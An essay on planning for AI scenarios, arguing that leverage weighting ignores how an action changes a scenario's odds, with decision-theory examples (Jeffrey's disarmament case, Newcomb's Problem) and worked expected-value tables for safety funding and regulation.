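# When planning for an AI scenario makes that scenario more likely

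## Choosing AI scenarios by how much one can change

People who work in AI safety and AI governance want the arrival of very capable AI to go well, but they disagree about how it will happen. AI systems might do all the work of AI research within two years, or not for another twenty. A few American companies might control the most capable systems, or governments might, or the technology might spread so widely that nobody controls it. To plan under this uncertainty, researchers, funders and officials use scenarios, which are broad descriptions of how AI development goes, such as "fully automated AI research by the end of 2027".

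Many scenarios depend on timelines, meaning how long AI will take to reach a stated level of capability. Short timelines mean a few years. The level matters as much as the date, and forecasters use different ones. Some use the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, uses a more demanding milestone, the full automation of AI research and development. In April 2026, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* ("SWE" is software engineering), he put the chance of reaching it by the end of 2028 at a bit below 30%, almost double his earlier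 figure.

Someone who accepts Greenblatt's number still has to decide what to do about the other 70%. Recruiting students or backing candidates for junior political office takes many years to have an effect, so it does little good if the decisive moment comes in 2028. Detailed plans for reducing risk with existing techniques are most useful in that case. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats a wide range of timelines as plausible, including the arrival of a very capable general system before the end of the decade. It covers only safety measures that developers can build into current AI systems and leaves out more foundational research, because a developer needs something ready if timelines turn out to be short. DeepMind could make that choice without believing that short timelines were the most likely.

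### Probability times leverage

Such choices depend on what is usually called leverage, meaning how much good a given effort does if a given scenario is the actual one. Leverage weighting means ranking actions or scenarios by the scenario's probability multiplied by one's leverage in it. Suppose a year of someone's work would do five units of good in a scenario with a 20% chance, and one unit in a scenario with an 80% chance. The unlikely scenario ranks higher, because it scores 1.0 and the likely one scores 0.8.

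An early worked version of the idea comes from Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, compared safety work aimed at AI arriving "soon" (within 20 years) with work aimed at AI arriving "later" (20 to 70 years out). He assumed that the chance of solving a problem of unknown difficulty rises with the logarithm of the work that goes into it, so that each doubling of effort buys the same improvement. An extra unit of work is then worth less the more work other people will do. This gives a ratio with three parts:

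value(soon) / value(later) = p(soon)/p(later) × n(soon)/n(later) × r(later)/r(soon)

Here p is the probability of the scenario, n is how relevant today's work will be in it, and r is the total work everyone will put into the problem before the solution is due. Cotton-Barratt collected guesses from researchers at the institute. The medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. His colleagues thought AI-soon was less than a quarter as likely as AI-later, but by these guesses extra work on it was still about three times as valuable.

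That result depends heavily on the last ratio, for which the five guesses ran from 1.4 to 30. It also leaves out the chance that work done now will attract more people later. When Cotton-Barratt built a second model in which attention to each problem compounds, work on the later scenario instead came out about 50% more valuable than work on the earlier one. He thought the truth lay somewhere between the two models, and concluded only that people might be putting too little work into the early scenarios.

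### Why short timelines attract effort

The most common reason people give for focusing on scenarios where AI arrives soon is that few people will have had the chance to work on making it safe, so each of them makes more of a difference. If it arrives in 2045, governments and large institutions will have had two decades to notice the problem.

Predictability also favors planning for short timelines. A planner who assumes them can guess which companies will build the decisive systems, roughly how they will build them, and who will hold political office at the time. Planners can guess very little of this for 2045, so much of their work for that scenario may not fit what happens.

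Many people in AI safety work at the leading AI companies or collaborate with them, so the ideas they have this year stand some chance of adoption. That advantage fades if other companies overtake the current leaders, a government takes over, or the centre of development moves to China. This proximity is therefore a reason to plan for scenarios in which AI advances quickly, before such changes happen. It is also a reason to plan for a few-actor scenario, in which a small number of companies, governments or people control the most capable AI, because someone who can influence one leading company can do more if four companies determine the outcome than if forty do.

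In *What timelines to act on*, Oscar Delaney gives arguments for preparing for short timelines and for long ones. One argument for short timelines is that someone who prepares for them can still change course if AI takes longer than expected, while someone who prepares for long timelines has no time to adjust if AI comes early. Delaney concedes that some long-timeline projects, such as building a community, need years of sequential work and can't be rushed at the end. He also argues that the choice depends on how dangerous one thinks AI is. Someone who believes that catastrophe is unlikely overall may think that most catastrophes happen when AI comes unusually fast, and should then worry most about those cases. Someone who believes that catastrophe is very likely may instead invest in the longer timelines, where survival is at least possible.

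Delaney also counts the youth of the field as a reason to plan for longer timelines, since many of its members are junior and will have far more influence in ten years. He tentatively suggests that people act on roughly their 30th-percentile timeline, the date before which they see only a 30% chance of AI arriving. These are all judgments, since nobody has measured the effects, and people who agree on the direction of each effect can still disagree a great deal about its size.

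### Levin's calculation

Trevor Levin's *Timelines to what?* (2026), published by the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, shows most clearly how much the size of one's effect matters. It considers someone deciding whether to get a master's degree in public policy. The degree would take up 2027 and 2028. From then until the end of 2036, the graduate would be 40% more effective than without it, and after that the degree would make no difference.

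The crude method is to pick one date for transformative AI, say the end of 2033, and count the working years before it. The person would work for seven years without the degree, or five years with it at 1.4 times the effect, which is equivalent to seven years without it, so the two options are equally good.

Levin objects to treating the date of an AI milestone as a deadline. Some of the decisions that shape how AI turns out come before the milestone, and others, such as what to do with the new capabilities, come after it. He asks what share of the important decisions will fall in each period, and calls this share "decision importance". His figures come from Greenblatt, who endorsed them in conversation. Levin then multiplies each share by a guess at leverage and rescales the results to add up to 100%.

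| Period | Decision importance | Leverage | Product | Share after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 45 | about 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 25 | about 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 20 | about 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13.3 | about 13% |

The last row doesn't affect the decision about the degree, because the two paths are equal by then. On decision importance alone, skipping the degree scores 15 + 25 + 20 = 60. Taking it scores nothing in the first period and 1.4 × 45 = 63 over the next two, so taking the degree is slightly better. With leverage included, skipping it scores about 87 and taking it about 61, so it is much better to start work now, even though one is less effective without the degree.

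Delaney writes of his multipliers, "Quite possibly these are totally wrong", since he adapted them from the median answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 internal survey. But the multiplier for the years before 2029 doesn't need to be as large as 3 to make skipping the degree the better choice. With the other figures unchanged, anything above 1.2 is enough. The multiplier also varies from person to person. An entry-level policy worker may have little access to anyone influential before 2029, and if that person's own multiplier is only 1, getting the degree is better. Delaney accounts for this by arguing that staff at leading AI companies should lean towards planning for very short timelines and high-school students for longer ones, even if they agree exactly on the probabilities.

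Levin suspects that the field's spread of effort is already fairly close to what follows from his numbers. He doesn't conclude that nobody should take a master's degree, or that the field should drop its slower projects.

### The case against a general preference for short timelines

*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a Forethought research note by Mia Taylor and William MacAskill, is the fullest challenge to the usual reasoning. They compare three scenarios, in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. They set aside how likely each is and ask where effort does the most good.

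Their answer depends on what the effort is for. Some work tries to prevent AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control over humanity's future against human wishes. Its value is the reduction in takeover risk multiplied by how good the future would be by default without a takeover. Other work tries to improve the future if no takeover happens, for instance by preventing a small group from using AI to seize power. Its value is the improvement multiplied by the chance of avoiding takeover. People who argue about timelines tend to consider only the first factor in each product. But preventing a takeover is worth less if the world is headed for dictatorship anyway, and improving the future without a takeover is worth less if a takeover is likely.

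For work against AI takeover, some considerations favour short timelines and others favour long ones. With short timelines, there is more risk to reduce and fewer people are working to reduce it. Longer timelines give the field time to grow. Much of AI safety's money and staff have come from the effective altruism community, which Taylor and MacAskill estimate has grown by 10 to 25% a year. Eight more years at that rate would multiply the community's resources by two to six. Longer timelines also give society more time to deal with the other dangers of the AI transition, but they make it more likely that authoritarian governments, especially China's, will control much of the future. On balance, Forethought rates the default future highest in the 2035 scenario.

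Experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once should probably still aim at the shorter end of a two-to-ten-year range, because so few others can do that work in time. Funders should aim at the longer end, because tens of billions of dollars are hard to spend well in a year or two, whereas a slower transition might let them pay for large numbers of AI researchers under human control. For work on improving the future if there is no takeover, Taylor and MacAskill favour timelines of ten years or more. They expect takeover to be less likely on those timelines and can't tell whether the available improvements would be larger or smaller.

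They call the note rough, and say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have put the best default future in the 2027 scenario instead. The split between the two kinds of work is less sensitive to such changes than the ranking is. Because of that split, a single multiplier for "short timelines", like Levin's 3, combines people and projects that may have more leverage under short timelines with others that may have less.

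### The probabilities stay put

These calculations take probability from a forecast, and the planner's effort enters only through leverage. Cotton-Barratt's second model lets work done today change how much work other people do later, but the chance that AI comes soon is the same in both of his models. Levin's 15% for the years before 2029 is the same whether one person or ten thousand act on it, and Forethought sets likelihood aside.

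That is harmless when the choice is one person's degree, but less safe when it is a large investment or a law. In the RAND study *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that a decision-maker can learn little from a 20% forecast about whether a given action would change that probability. They also observe that optimistic forecasts of AI progress attract money and talent, which may speed up that progress.

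Planning for short timelines, for example, can make them more likely. Forethought notes that investing in the current front-runner companies is most valuable if timelines are short, since a slump or a new competitor has less time to wipe out the gains. A charitable fund might follow this reasoning and buy newly issued shares in a leading AI company, hoping to be rich and well placed in the critical years. If the company spends the money on chips and engineers, fully automated AI research by 2028 becomes somewhat more likely than it was when the fund decided to invest.

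An advocate who expects a handful of AI companies to decide everything might press for strict safety rules designed around those companies. Such rules can do good, but Sarma and colleagues warn that badly designed ones impose compliance costs that large incumbents can bear but startups can't, and that barriers to open-source development can concentrate power in a few leading laboratories. If the rules drive out smaller developers, the advocate will have helped create the concentration they expected.

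## Checking whether a scenario's odds depend on the choice

The charitable fund and the advocate of strict rules both fail to ask whether acting on a scenario changes its odds. Decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, has a standard example of this mistake involving nuclear weapons.

### Jeffrey's disarmament example

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey gave the example in *The Logic of Decision* (1965, second edition 1983), under the heading "Dominance, and a Fallacy". A country must choose between arming itself with nuclear weapons and disarming. War would be less terrible without nuclear weapons, and peace would be safer without them, because they can cause accidents. There will be either war or peace, so it seems the country should disarm. Decision theorists say that disarming "dominates" arming, meaning it has the better outcome in every possible case.

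This argument ignores deterrence. If nuclear weapons discourage attack, disarming makes war more likely, and even a milder war may be worse than an armed peace. Jeffrey points out that the argument needs the extra premise that the probabilities of war and peace are the same whichever option the country chooses.

Michael Titelbaum, in *Decision Theory*, a textbook chapter, puts numbers on the example. He assumes that a rival country will copy whatever the first one does, and scores the outcomes like this:

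| | War | Peace |
|---|---|---|
| Arm | −100 | 0 |
| Disarm | −50 | 50 |

Disarming scores 50 more than arming whether or not there is a war. But someone who believes in deterrence might put the chance of war at 10% if both countries arm and 80% if both disarm. Arming then scores −100 × 0.1 + 0 × 0.9 = −10, and disarming scores −50 × 0.8 + 50 × 0.2 = −30, so arming is better.

Someone who believes in deterrence may be wrong about how much arming reduces the chance of war. With Titelbaum's scores, disarming is still better unless it raises the chance of war by more than 50 percentage points. If it raised the chance only from 10% to 40%, disarming would score 10 and arming −10. The original argument fails when the odds depend on the choice, but its conclusion that disarming is better can still be right.

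A supporter of disarmament can also defend the premise itself. The blog post *Commonplaces and Comments 5* (2011), which quotes Jeffrey's statement of the premise, describes one way to do this. The supporter grants that weapons make deliberate war less likely, but argues that they make accidental war more likely by about as much. The overall probability of war is then about the same either way, even though the choice affects the probability of each kind.

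### Fixed and act-dependent probabilities

There are two ways to calculate the expected value of an act, and they differ only in which probabilities they use. The statistician Leonard Savage used fixed probabilities:

value(A) = P(S₁) × u(A, S₁) + P(S₂) × u(A, S₂) + …

Here A is the act, S₁, S₂ and so on are the scenarios, and u(A, S₁) is how good things are if one does A and S₁ obtains. Jeffrey's formula has act-dependent probabilities instead:

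value(A) = P(S₁ | A) × u(A, S₁) + P(S₂ | A) × u(A, S₂) + …

P(S₁ | A) is the probability of S₁ given that one does A. Jeffrey's extra premise is that P(S | A) = P(S) for every scenario and every act under consideration. If this holds, the two formulas give the same results.

Leverage weighting uses fixed probabilities. Multiplying each scenario's probability by its leverage and adding up the results gives the same value that Savage's formula would give for making an effort rather than not making it. Leverage weighting therefore needs Jeffrey's premise too.

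A more everyday example is a student deciding whether to study for an exam. She reasons that studying is wasted effort whether she is going to pass or fail, so she may as well enjoy herself. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a chapter of the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, gives her scores of 5 for passing without studying, 1 for passing after studying, −2 for failing without studying and −8 for failing after studying. Not studying is better by 4 if she passes and by 6 if she fails. But she has a 90% chance of passing if she studies and a 20% chance if she doesn't, so studying scores 0.1 on average and not studying scores −0.6.

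A scenario can be possible under either choice but more likely under one of them. The student's table looks sound because all four combinations are possible, including studying and failing, and passing without studying. Similarly, a planner can imagine an AI race whether or not a fund invests in the leading company, but this doesn't show whether the race is equally likely in both cases.

Nate Charlow discusses a related argument in *Modus Ponens and the Logic of Decision* (2020). During an air raid in wartime Britain, someone reasons that precautions are pointless because they won't work if he is going to be killed and aren't needed if he isn't. People can argue against restraint in AI development in the same way, by saying that it is useless if there is going to be a race and unnecessary if there isn't. But the main purpose of restraint is to make a race less likely, just as precautions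 in an air raid are meant to make death less likely.

### Redescribing the scenarios

Savage knew that his formula fails when the act changes the odds. His remedy was to redescribe the possibilities so that the decision-maker can't affect them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* applies this to a smoker deciding whether to quit. Smoking affects how long the smoker will live, so instead of listing possible lifespans, the smoker can list the ways their body might react to smoking, which quitting doesn't change.

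For the disarmament example, one can replace "war" and "peace" with statements about what would lead to war. The philosopher David Lewis called such a statement a dependency hypothesis. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains, it specifies how the things one cares about do and do not depend on one's present acts. The following odds are one set that fits Titelbaum's figures:

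| Hypothesis | Probability | Arm | Disarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| War comes either way | 10% | −100 | −50 |
| War comes only if the country disarms | 70% | 0 | −50 |
| Peace lasts either way | 20% | 0 | 50 |

The probabilities in this table don't depend on the choice, so Savage's formula works. It gives the same values as Jeffrey's, −10 for arming and −30 for disarming. Disarming no longer dominates, because arming is better in the middle row.

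An American official planning for an AI race with China can do the same by asking how China would respond to each American policy, rather than how likely a race is. China might race whatever the United States does, race only if the United States does, or hold back in either case. It might also race only if the United States holds back, because it sees a chance to get ahead. American policy today doesn't change which of these is true, but it does affect whether a race follows.

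Redescribing the scenarios doesn't make the official's job easier. Estimating how another government would respond is at least as hard as estimating how likely a race is, and forecasts of outcomes don't help much with predicting the response. Jeffrey's formula lets a planner keep the familiar scenarios, but the planner then has to estimate separate odds for each act. With either method, the planner has to estimate what the act would change.

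### Which AI scenarios can people change?

Some facts about AI are fixed, even though nobody knows them yet, and no investment or law can change them. One is the difficulty of alignment, which means making a given kind of AI system reliably pursue the goals its developers intend. Another is the smallest amount of computation needed to automate AI research.

Research can still change what people believe about a fixed fact. If an experiment shows that a popular safety technique fails, researchers may think alignment is more likely to be hard, but the experiment hasn't made it any harder. A new safety technique makes success more likely in the scenario where alignment is hard, without changing how hard the problem was to begin with. Leverage already includes this effect because it occurs within the scenario.

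Race intensity, the number of developers and political will are different, because they consist of what people do and want. Most of the scenarios that planners discuss combine facts of both kinds:

| Scenario | Part that nobody can change | Part that people can change | Sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligning systems like today's is very hard | How hard it is | None, though developers could build other systems | Fixed |
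| A modest amount of computation is enough to automate AI research | The minimum that suffices | None, though research can reveal it sooner | Fixed |
| AI does all AI research by the end of 2028 | The computation and ideas this requires | Investment, chip supply, regulation | Mixed |
| Progress speeds up sharply once AI does the research | How fast new ideas get harder to find | How much computing power AI researchers get, limits on their use | Mixed |
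| A few companies control the most capable AI | How strongly costs favour large developers | Investment, licensing rules, open release of models | Mostly changeable |
| The United States and China race | Little | Spending, public statements, agreements | Changeable |
| A government takes over AI development | Little | Laws, lobbying, the companies' own choices | Changeable |
| Voters and politicians demand strict regulation | Little | Campaigns, media coverage, how companies behave | Changeable |

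Timelines are the mixed case that matters most for planning. The date when AI does all AI research depends partly on how much computation and how many new ideas this takes, which is fixed, and partly on how quickly people supply them, which depends on their choices. As a hypothetical example, suppose there is a 20% chance that the requirements are so low that AI meets them by the end of 2028 even if investment falls, a 10% chance that AI meets them by then only if investment stays high, and a 70% chance that it doesn't in either case. The probability of the scenario is then 30% if investment stays high and 20% if it falls. Even a planner who controlled all investment could change the probability by only ten percentage points, and a single fund could change it by much less.

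Whether a scenario counts as fixed also depends on which acts one is comparing. Kevin Dorst's *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory* sets out a definition by the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper, in which a state is causally independent of the choice between two acts if it would hold under one act exactly when it would hold under the other. Someone choosing between two thesis topics in AI law can probably treat the intensity of the AI race as fixed. A foundation choosing between shares in a leading AI company and government bonds has less reason to do so, because its options differ in how much money they give to one of the competitors.

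The sorting can also change with time. Brian Skyrms notes in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* (1990) that choosing an option can be first a consequence, then an act, then part of the state of the world. Investors and regulators can still influence a data centre that a company is considering in 2026. If the company has built it by 2028, planners then have to take it as given. Similarly, an official who inherits a race cannot undo the earlier rounds but can still influence the next one.

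### When a choice is only a sign

The probability of a scenario "given" an act can mean two things. In causal decision theory, it means how likely the scenario would be if one performed the act. In evidential decision theory, which grew out of Jeffrey's formula, it means how likely one should think the scenario is on learning that one will perform the act.

The two readings usually agree because, as Joyce (2009) observes, acts typically indicate outcomes only to the extent that they promote or prevent them. For example, a fund might buy shares in an AI company, giving it money for chips that speed up its research. News that the fund will buy is then evidence of faster progress only because the purchase causes it. A planner who expects an act to change a scenario's odds in this way gets the same answer from both theories.

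Evidential and causal decision theory can recommend different choices when a choice is a sign of something it doesn't affect. The standard example is Newcomb's Problem. A very reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box if it expected the player to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the player also to take an open box holding a thousand dollars. The contents are settled before the player chooses, so taking only the closed box is a sign that the million is there but doesn't put it there. Some versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma are more realistic examples. Two suspects who can't communicate must each decide whether to confess. In the version in *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, both get five years if both confess and one year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other gets eight years. Suppose the two suspects think so much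 alike that each is 80% confident the other will make the same choice. Evidential decision theory recommends staying silent, because the expected sentence is 2.4 years, compared with 4 years for confessing. Causal decision theory recommends confessing, because one suspect's silence doesn't make the other stay silent, and confessing means a shorter sentence whatever the other does.

AI planners can be in a similar position. Many of them have read the same forecasts and know the same arguments about leverage, so one planner's choice is some evidence of what the others will choose, even if none of them hears of it. Suppose twenty similar foundations are each deciding whether to buy shares in a leading AI company, and each purchase would raise the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 by 0.1 percentage points. One foundation expects fifteen of the other nineteen to buy if it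 buys, and only five if it doesn't. On the causal reading, its purchase raises the chance by 0.1 points. On the evidential reading, the foundation also counts the ten additional purchases it expects if it buys, for a total of 1.1 points. On either reading, it would count any purchases that its own purchase led others to make, because it would have caused them.

Philosophers have argued about such cases for more than fifty years without reaching agreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes the causal side, arguing that a good decision aims at a good outcome rather than at evidence of one. In favor of the evidential side, people who follow evidential decision theory tend to end up better off in these cases. According to Skyrms, such examples convinced Jeffrey that the best choice isn't always the one his original formula ranks highest. In a later chapter, *Decision*, Jeffrey questioned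 whether people in such situations are making a decision at all. He suggested that a smoker who believes a gene causes both smoking and cancer is mostly trying to find out what they are already disposed to do.

Defenders of evidential decision theory reply that the two theories often agree in realistic cases. If the gene works by causing a desire to smoke, a person who notices the desire already has the evidence about the gene, and lighting a cigarette adds none. Similarly, the foundation knows which arguments it has read and how convincing it finds them, so it may already be able to estimate how many of the others will buy. If its final decision doesn't change that estimate, the evidential figure also falls to 0.1 points. This reply is weaker if the foundations are alike in some way that none of them notices until it decides, such as how they break a near tie.

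A planner doesn't have to settle the philosophical question before acting. It is enough to work out the effect under each reading and check whether the two readings favour different choices. They do for a foundation whose purchase looks worthwhile if the effect is 0.1 points but harmful if it is 1.1 points.

People who look to the past for evidence can also mistake signs for causes. When AI systems improve quickly, more people start planning for short timelines, and the same improvements are a reason to expect further progress soon. Short-timeline planning and fast progress would therefore tend to occur together even if the planning had no effect. To estimate how much the planning contributed, one has to ask how fast progress would have been without it.

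## Counting the effect on the odds

An action that makes a bad scenario more likely can still be worth taking if it does enough good in that scenario. To judge whether it does, a planner has to measure the increase in likelihood and the good done on the same scale, which takes only a little algebra.

### The value of an action

Suppose a planner has listed the scenarios so that exactly one of them will happen. Each has a probability p and a value v, meaning how good things are if it happens. The expected value is Σ p × v, where Σ means adding up over all the scenarios. An action changes each probability by some amount Δp and each value by some amount Δv, so the new expected value is Σ (p + Δp) × (v + Δv). Multiplying this out and subtracting the old total gives the value of the action:

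value of the action = Σ p × Δv + Σ Δp × v + Σ Δp × Δv

Σ p × Δv is the effect within the scenarios, and Σ Δp × v is the effect on the odds. Σ Δp × Δv is a correction, usually small, for actions that have both effects. If an action improves a scenario and also makes it more likely, the improvement is more likely to matter.

Leverage weighting adds up p × Δv across scenarios, where Δv is how much an action changes the value of a scenario, assuming the scenario happens. It leaves out the action's effect on p. An action that only makes a bad scenario less likely has a Δv of zero in every scenario, so it scores zero, however much it lowers the odds.

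Whether an action counts as prevention depends on how the planner defines the scenarios. If they are "AI takeover" and "no AI takeover", work that reduces the risk of takeover changes their odds. If the scenarios are different dates for automated AI research, the same work improves outcomes within each one. Forethought's measure of work against takeover therefore includes an effect on the odds of takeover, but not on the odds of its three timelines. Either definition works, as long as the planner counts each effect only once.

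### A worked example

Suppose fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 is a hard scenario, one that goes worse by default than its alternative. Say it has a 30% chance and a value of 20 on a scale from 0 to 100, and the alternative, in which automation comes later, has a 70% chance and a value of 70. The expected value is then 0.30 × 20 + 0.70 × 70 = 55.

A foundation could pay for a safety programme at the leading AI companies, which would raise the value of the hard scenario from 20 to 24. The programme would also make the companies' systems more reliable and easier to sell. That would attract investment and raise the chance of the hard scenario from 30% to 32%. Leverage weighting gives the programme a score of 0.30 × 4 = 1.2. But the expected value would rise only from 0.30 × 20 + 0.70 × 70 = 55 to 0.32 × 24 + 0.68 × 70 = 55.28, a gain of 0.28.

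The foundation could instead campaign for limits on the computing power that companies devote to automated AI research. Suppose this would lower the chance of the hard scenario from 30% to 27% and change nothing else. The expected value would be 0.27 × 20 + 0.73 × 70 = 56.5, a gain of 1.5.

| | Safety programme | Campaign for limits |
|---|---|---|
| Effect within the scenarios | +1.2 | 0 |
| Effect on the odds | −1.0 | +1.5 |
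| Correction for having both effects | +0.08 | 0 |
| Total | +0.28 | +1.5 |

Leverage weighting prefers the programme by 1.2 to nothing, while the full calculation prefers the campaign by a wide margin.

The programme would still be worthwhile if it raised the odds a little more. With the programme in place, the hard scenario is worth 24 and the alternative 70, a gap of 46. Each percentage point of probability that moves to the hard scenario therefore costs 0.46, and the programme breaks even when it moves 1.2 / 0.46, or about 2.6 points. If it moved four points, it would do harm, with a loss of 0.64. For any two scenarios, if the action leaves the alternative's value unchanged:

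break-even rise = p × Δv / (gap − Δv)

Here p and Δv belong to the hard scenario, and the gap is the difference in value before the action.

Economists who study accident prevention use the same calculation. In *The economics of self-protection*, Peter (2024) compares two levels of effort by multiplying the improvement in the odds by the gaps between outcomes, then subtracting the loss the extra effort causes within each outcome. He measures the gaps with the extra effort already in place, as in the break-even calculation, so he needs no separate correction.

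A planner can keep leverage weighting and still get the right answer by redescribing the scenarios, as Savage suggested. The foundation's campaign makes a difference only in the 3% of cases where the hard scenario would happen without the campaign but not with it. If the planner treats "the campaign would prevent the hard scenario" as a separate scenario, the campaign's leverage there is the full gap of 50, and 0.03 × 50 is again 1.5.

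The value of preventing a scenario also depends on what replaces it. Suppose there are three scenarios: a race worth 20, control by a single company worth 30, and slower development worth 70. Strict licensing rules that cut the chance of a race by three percentage points gain 1.5 if slower development replaces it, but only 0.3 if a single company takes control. If the rules also drive out startups that would have kept the market open, the chance of single-company control might rise by six points and the chance of slower development fall by three. The result is a loss of 0.9, even though a race is less likely. Peter doesn't count such measures as self-protection, the economists' term for making a loss less likely, because they prevent some large losses by causing a greater number of small ones.

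### When leaving out the odds matters

The table below shows how much an action can raise the chance of the hard scenario before it does more harm than good. The hard scenario again has a 30% chance and a value of 20.

| Gain within the hard scenario | Alternative worth 30 | Alternative worth 70 | Alternative worth 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 points | 0.6 points | 0.4 points |
| 4 | 20 points | 2.6 points | 1.6 points |
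| 10 | No limit | 7.5 points | 4.3 points |

Leverage weighting is most misleading when the scenarios differ greatly in value and the action improves the hard one only slightly. If the alternative is worth 100 and the action adds one unit, raising the hard scenario's odds by less than half a percentage point cancels the benefit. If the alternative is worth 30, an action that adds four units can raise those odds by almost 20 percentage points and still do some good. An action that adds ten makes the two scenarios equally good, so a change in the odds no longer matters.

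Planners who follow leverage weighting often work on scenarios that are much worse by default than the alternatives. They focus on short timelines because the risk of takeover is higher there, and that higher risk also means that making short timelines more likely does more harm.

Taylor and MacAskill's estimates for Forethought give some idea of how wide the gap could be. Each multiplied four probabilities: avoiding extreme concentration of power, avoiding other catastrophes, giving power to people whose values are good enough, and avoiding later failures of reflection or bargaining between different values. On a scale where a near-best future counts as 1, Taylor's result was 0.21 if AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027 and 0.27 if this happens by 2035. MacAskill's figures were 0.044 and 0.068.

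These figures assume no AI takeover, so comparing the scenarios as a whole also requires the chance of avoiding one. Suppose that chance is 70% in the 2027 scenario and 80% in the 2035 scenario. Taylor's values then become 0.147 and 0.216. A project that cuts the risk of takeover in the 2027 scenario by one percentage point adds 0.0021 to that scenario's value. If the scenario has a 20% chance of happening, the project breaks even when it shifts about 0.6 percentage points of probability from 2035 to 2027. With MacAskill's figures, the break-even shift is about 0.4 points. Taylor and MacAskill differ by a factor of four or more on how good the future is likely to be, but the break-even shifts are similar because they depend only on the ratios between the values.

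On the same estimates, delay can also be bad. Taylor gives the 2045 scenario 0.14, and MacAskill gives it 0.043. Even with a 90% chance of avoiding takeover in 2045, that scenario is worse than the 2035 one on both sets of figures. On Taylor's figures, moving a percentage point of probability from 2035 to 2045 loses more than moving one from 2027 to 2035 gains.

Gaps in risk can be much wider when the scenarios differ in how much governments and companies do about safety. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, puts the risk of AI takeover at 7% if strong international cooperation allows ten years of safety work, and at 75% if almost nobody makes a dedicated effort. Shifting one percentage point of probability from the worse scenario to the better one would lower the overall risk by 0.68 points. If the worse scenario has a 25% chance, an action that helps only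 in that scenario would have to cut its takeover risk by 2.7 points to lower the overall risk by the same amount.

That comparison may overstate the benefit of prevention. Governments are more likely to cooperate when the danger is obvious, and an obvious danger may also be easier to fix. A campaign that brings about cooperation when the danger is less obvious might therefore lower the risk by less than 68 points. The benefit of an action depends on the gap in risk for the cases it would tip from one scenario to the other, which can differ from the gap between the averages.

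For many decisions, such as a student's choice between two thesis topics, the effect on the odds is negligible, so leverage weighting can safely ignore it. This saves a great deal of work, because leverage weighting requires estimating only the change an action makes within each scenario. Counting the effect on the odds also requires judging how good each scenario is overall.

### Self-insurance and self-protection

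Economists have studied the choice between preparing for a loss and preventing it since 1972, when Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker named the two approaches self-insurance and self-protection. Self-insurance makes a loss smaller if it happens, and self-protection makes it less likely. In *Prevention and precaution*, Courbage, Rey and Treich give sprinklers and seat belts as examples of self-insurance, and door locks as an example of self-protection. Good brakes are both, because they prevent some crashes and make others less severe.

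A plan for containing an AI system that has started to misbehave is self-insurance, while a treaty that makes a race less likely is self-protection. The foundation's safety programme is self-insurance that also raises the odds of the harm it prepares for, like a sprinkler system whose wiring occasionally starts a fire.

Ehrlich and Becker found that insurance and self-insurance are substitutes. When insurance becomes more expensive and the chance of a loss stays the same, people buy less of it and do more to limit the damage themselves. Insurance can discourage or encourage self-protection. Suppose a fire would cost a homeowner $100,000, and better wiring would lower the yearly chance of one from 2% to 1%. The wiring saves an uninsured owner $1,000 a year on average. If insurance pays 90% of the damage, the owner saves only $100 and the insurer saves $900. The owner then has less reason to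 prevent fires, a problem economists call moral hazard. But an insurer that knows about the wiring can lower the premium by up to $900, which restores the owner's reason to install it. Insurers can't reward precautions they can't observe, and Ehrlich and Becker expected insurance to usually discourage prevention in that case, as the blog Healthcare Economist explains.

Only part of this carries over to AI scenarios. No insurer could compensate humanity for an AI takeover or a permanent dictatorship, so no one can earn a lower premium by helping to prevent one. But reducing the harm such a scenario would do still makes preventing it less important.

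This is correct for someone who cares about everyone's welfare, because prevention is worth less when there is less to lose. It becomes moral hazard when the decision-makers are better protected than everyone else. A fund that owns shares in a leading AI company may be rich and influential if AI research becomes automated by 2028, even if that scenario is bad for most people. The shares narrow the gap between the scenarios for the fund but not for the public, so the fund has less self-interested reason to prevent the bad one. It can avoid this problem by using the public's gap in its calculations.

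Self-protection also tends to benefit people who didn't invest in it. Courbage and colleagues describe a model by Howard Kunreuther and Alexander Muermann in which one person's accident can spread to others. When the people in the model can't coordinate, they invest too little in self-protection because each ignores the benefit to the rest. *National Adversity* (Ihori and McGuire, 2008) applies self-insurance and self-protection to countries managing their security. A country that makes an AI race less likely gives its rivals much of the benefit, so it may do too little to prevent one even if its officials count the effect on the odds correctly.

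### How preparation and prevention affect each other

In the worked example, the hard scenario is worth 50 less than the alternative and has a 30% chance, so the expected loss from it is 0.30 × 50 = 15. Suppose a large preparation effort would halve the gap to 25, and a large prevention effort would halve the probability to 15%. Either one alone would reduce the expected loss by 7.5. Together they would reduce it by 11.25, to 0.15 × 25 = 3.75. The second effort would therefore contribute a reduction of only 3.75, half of what it would have contributed alone.

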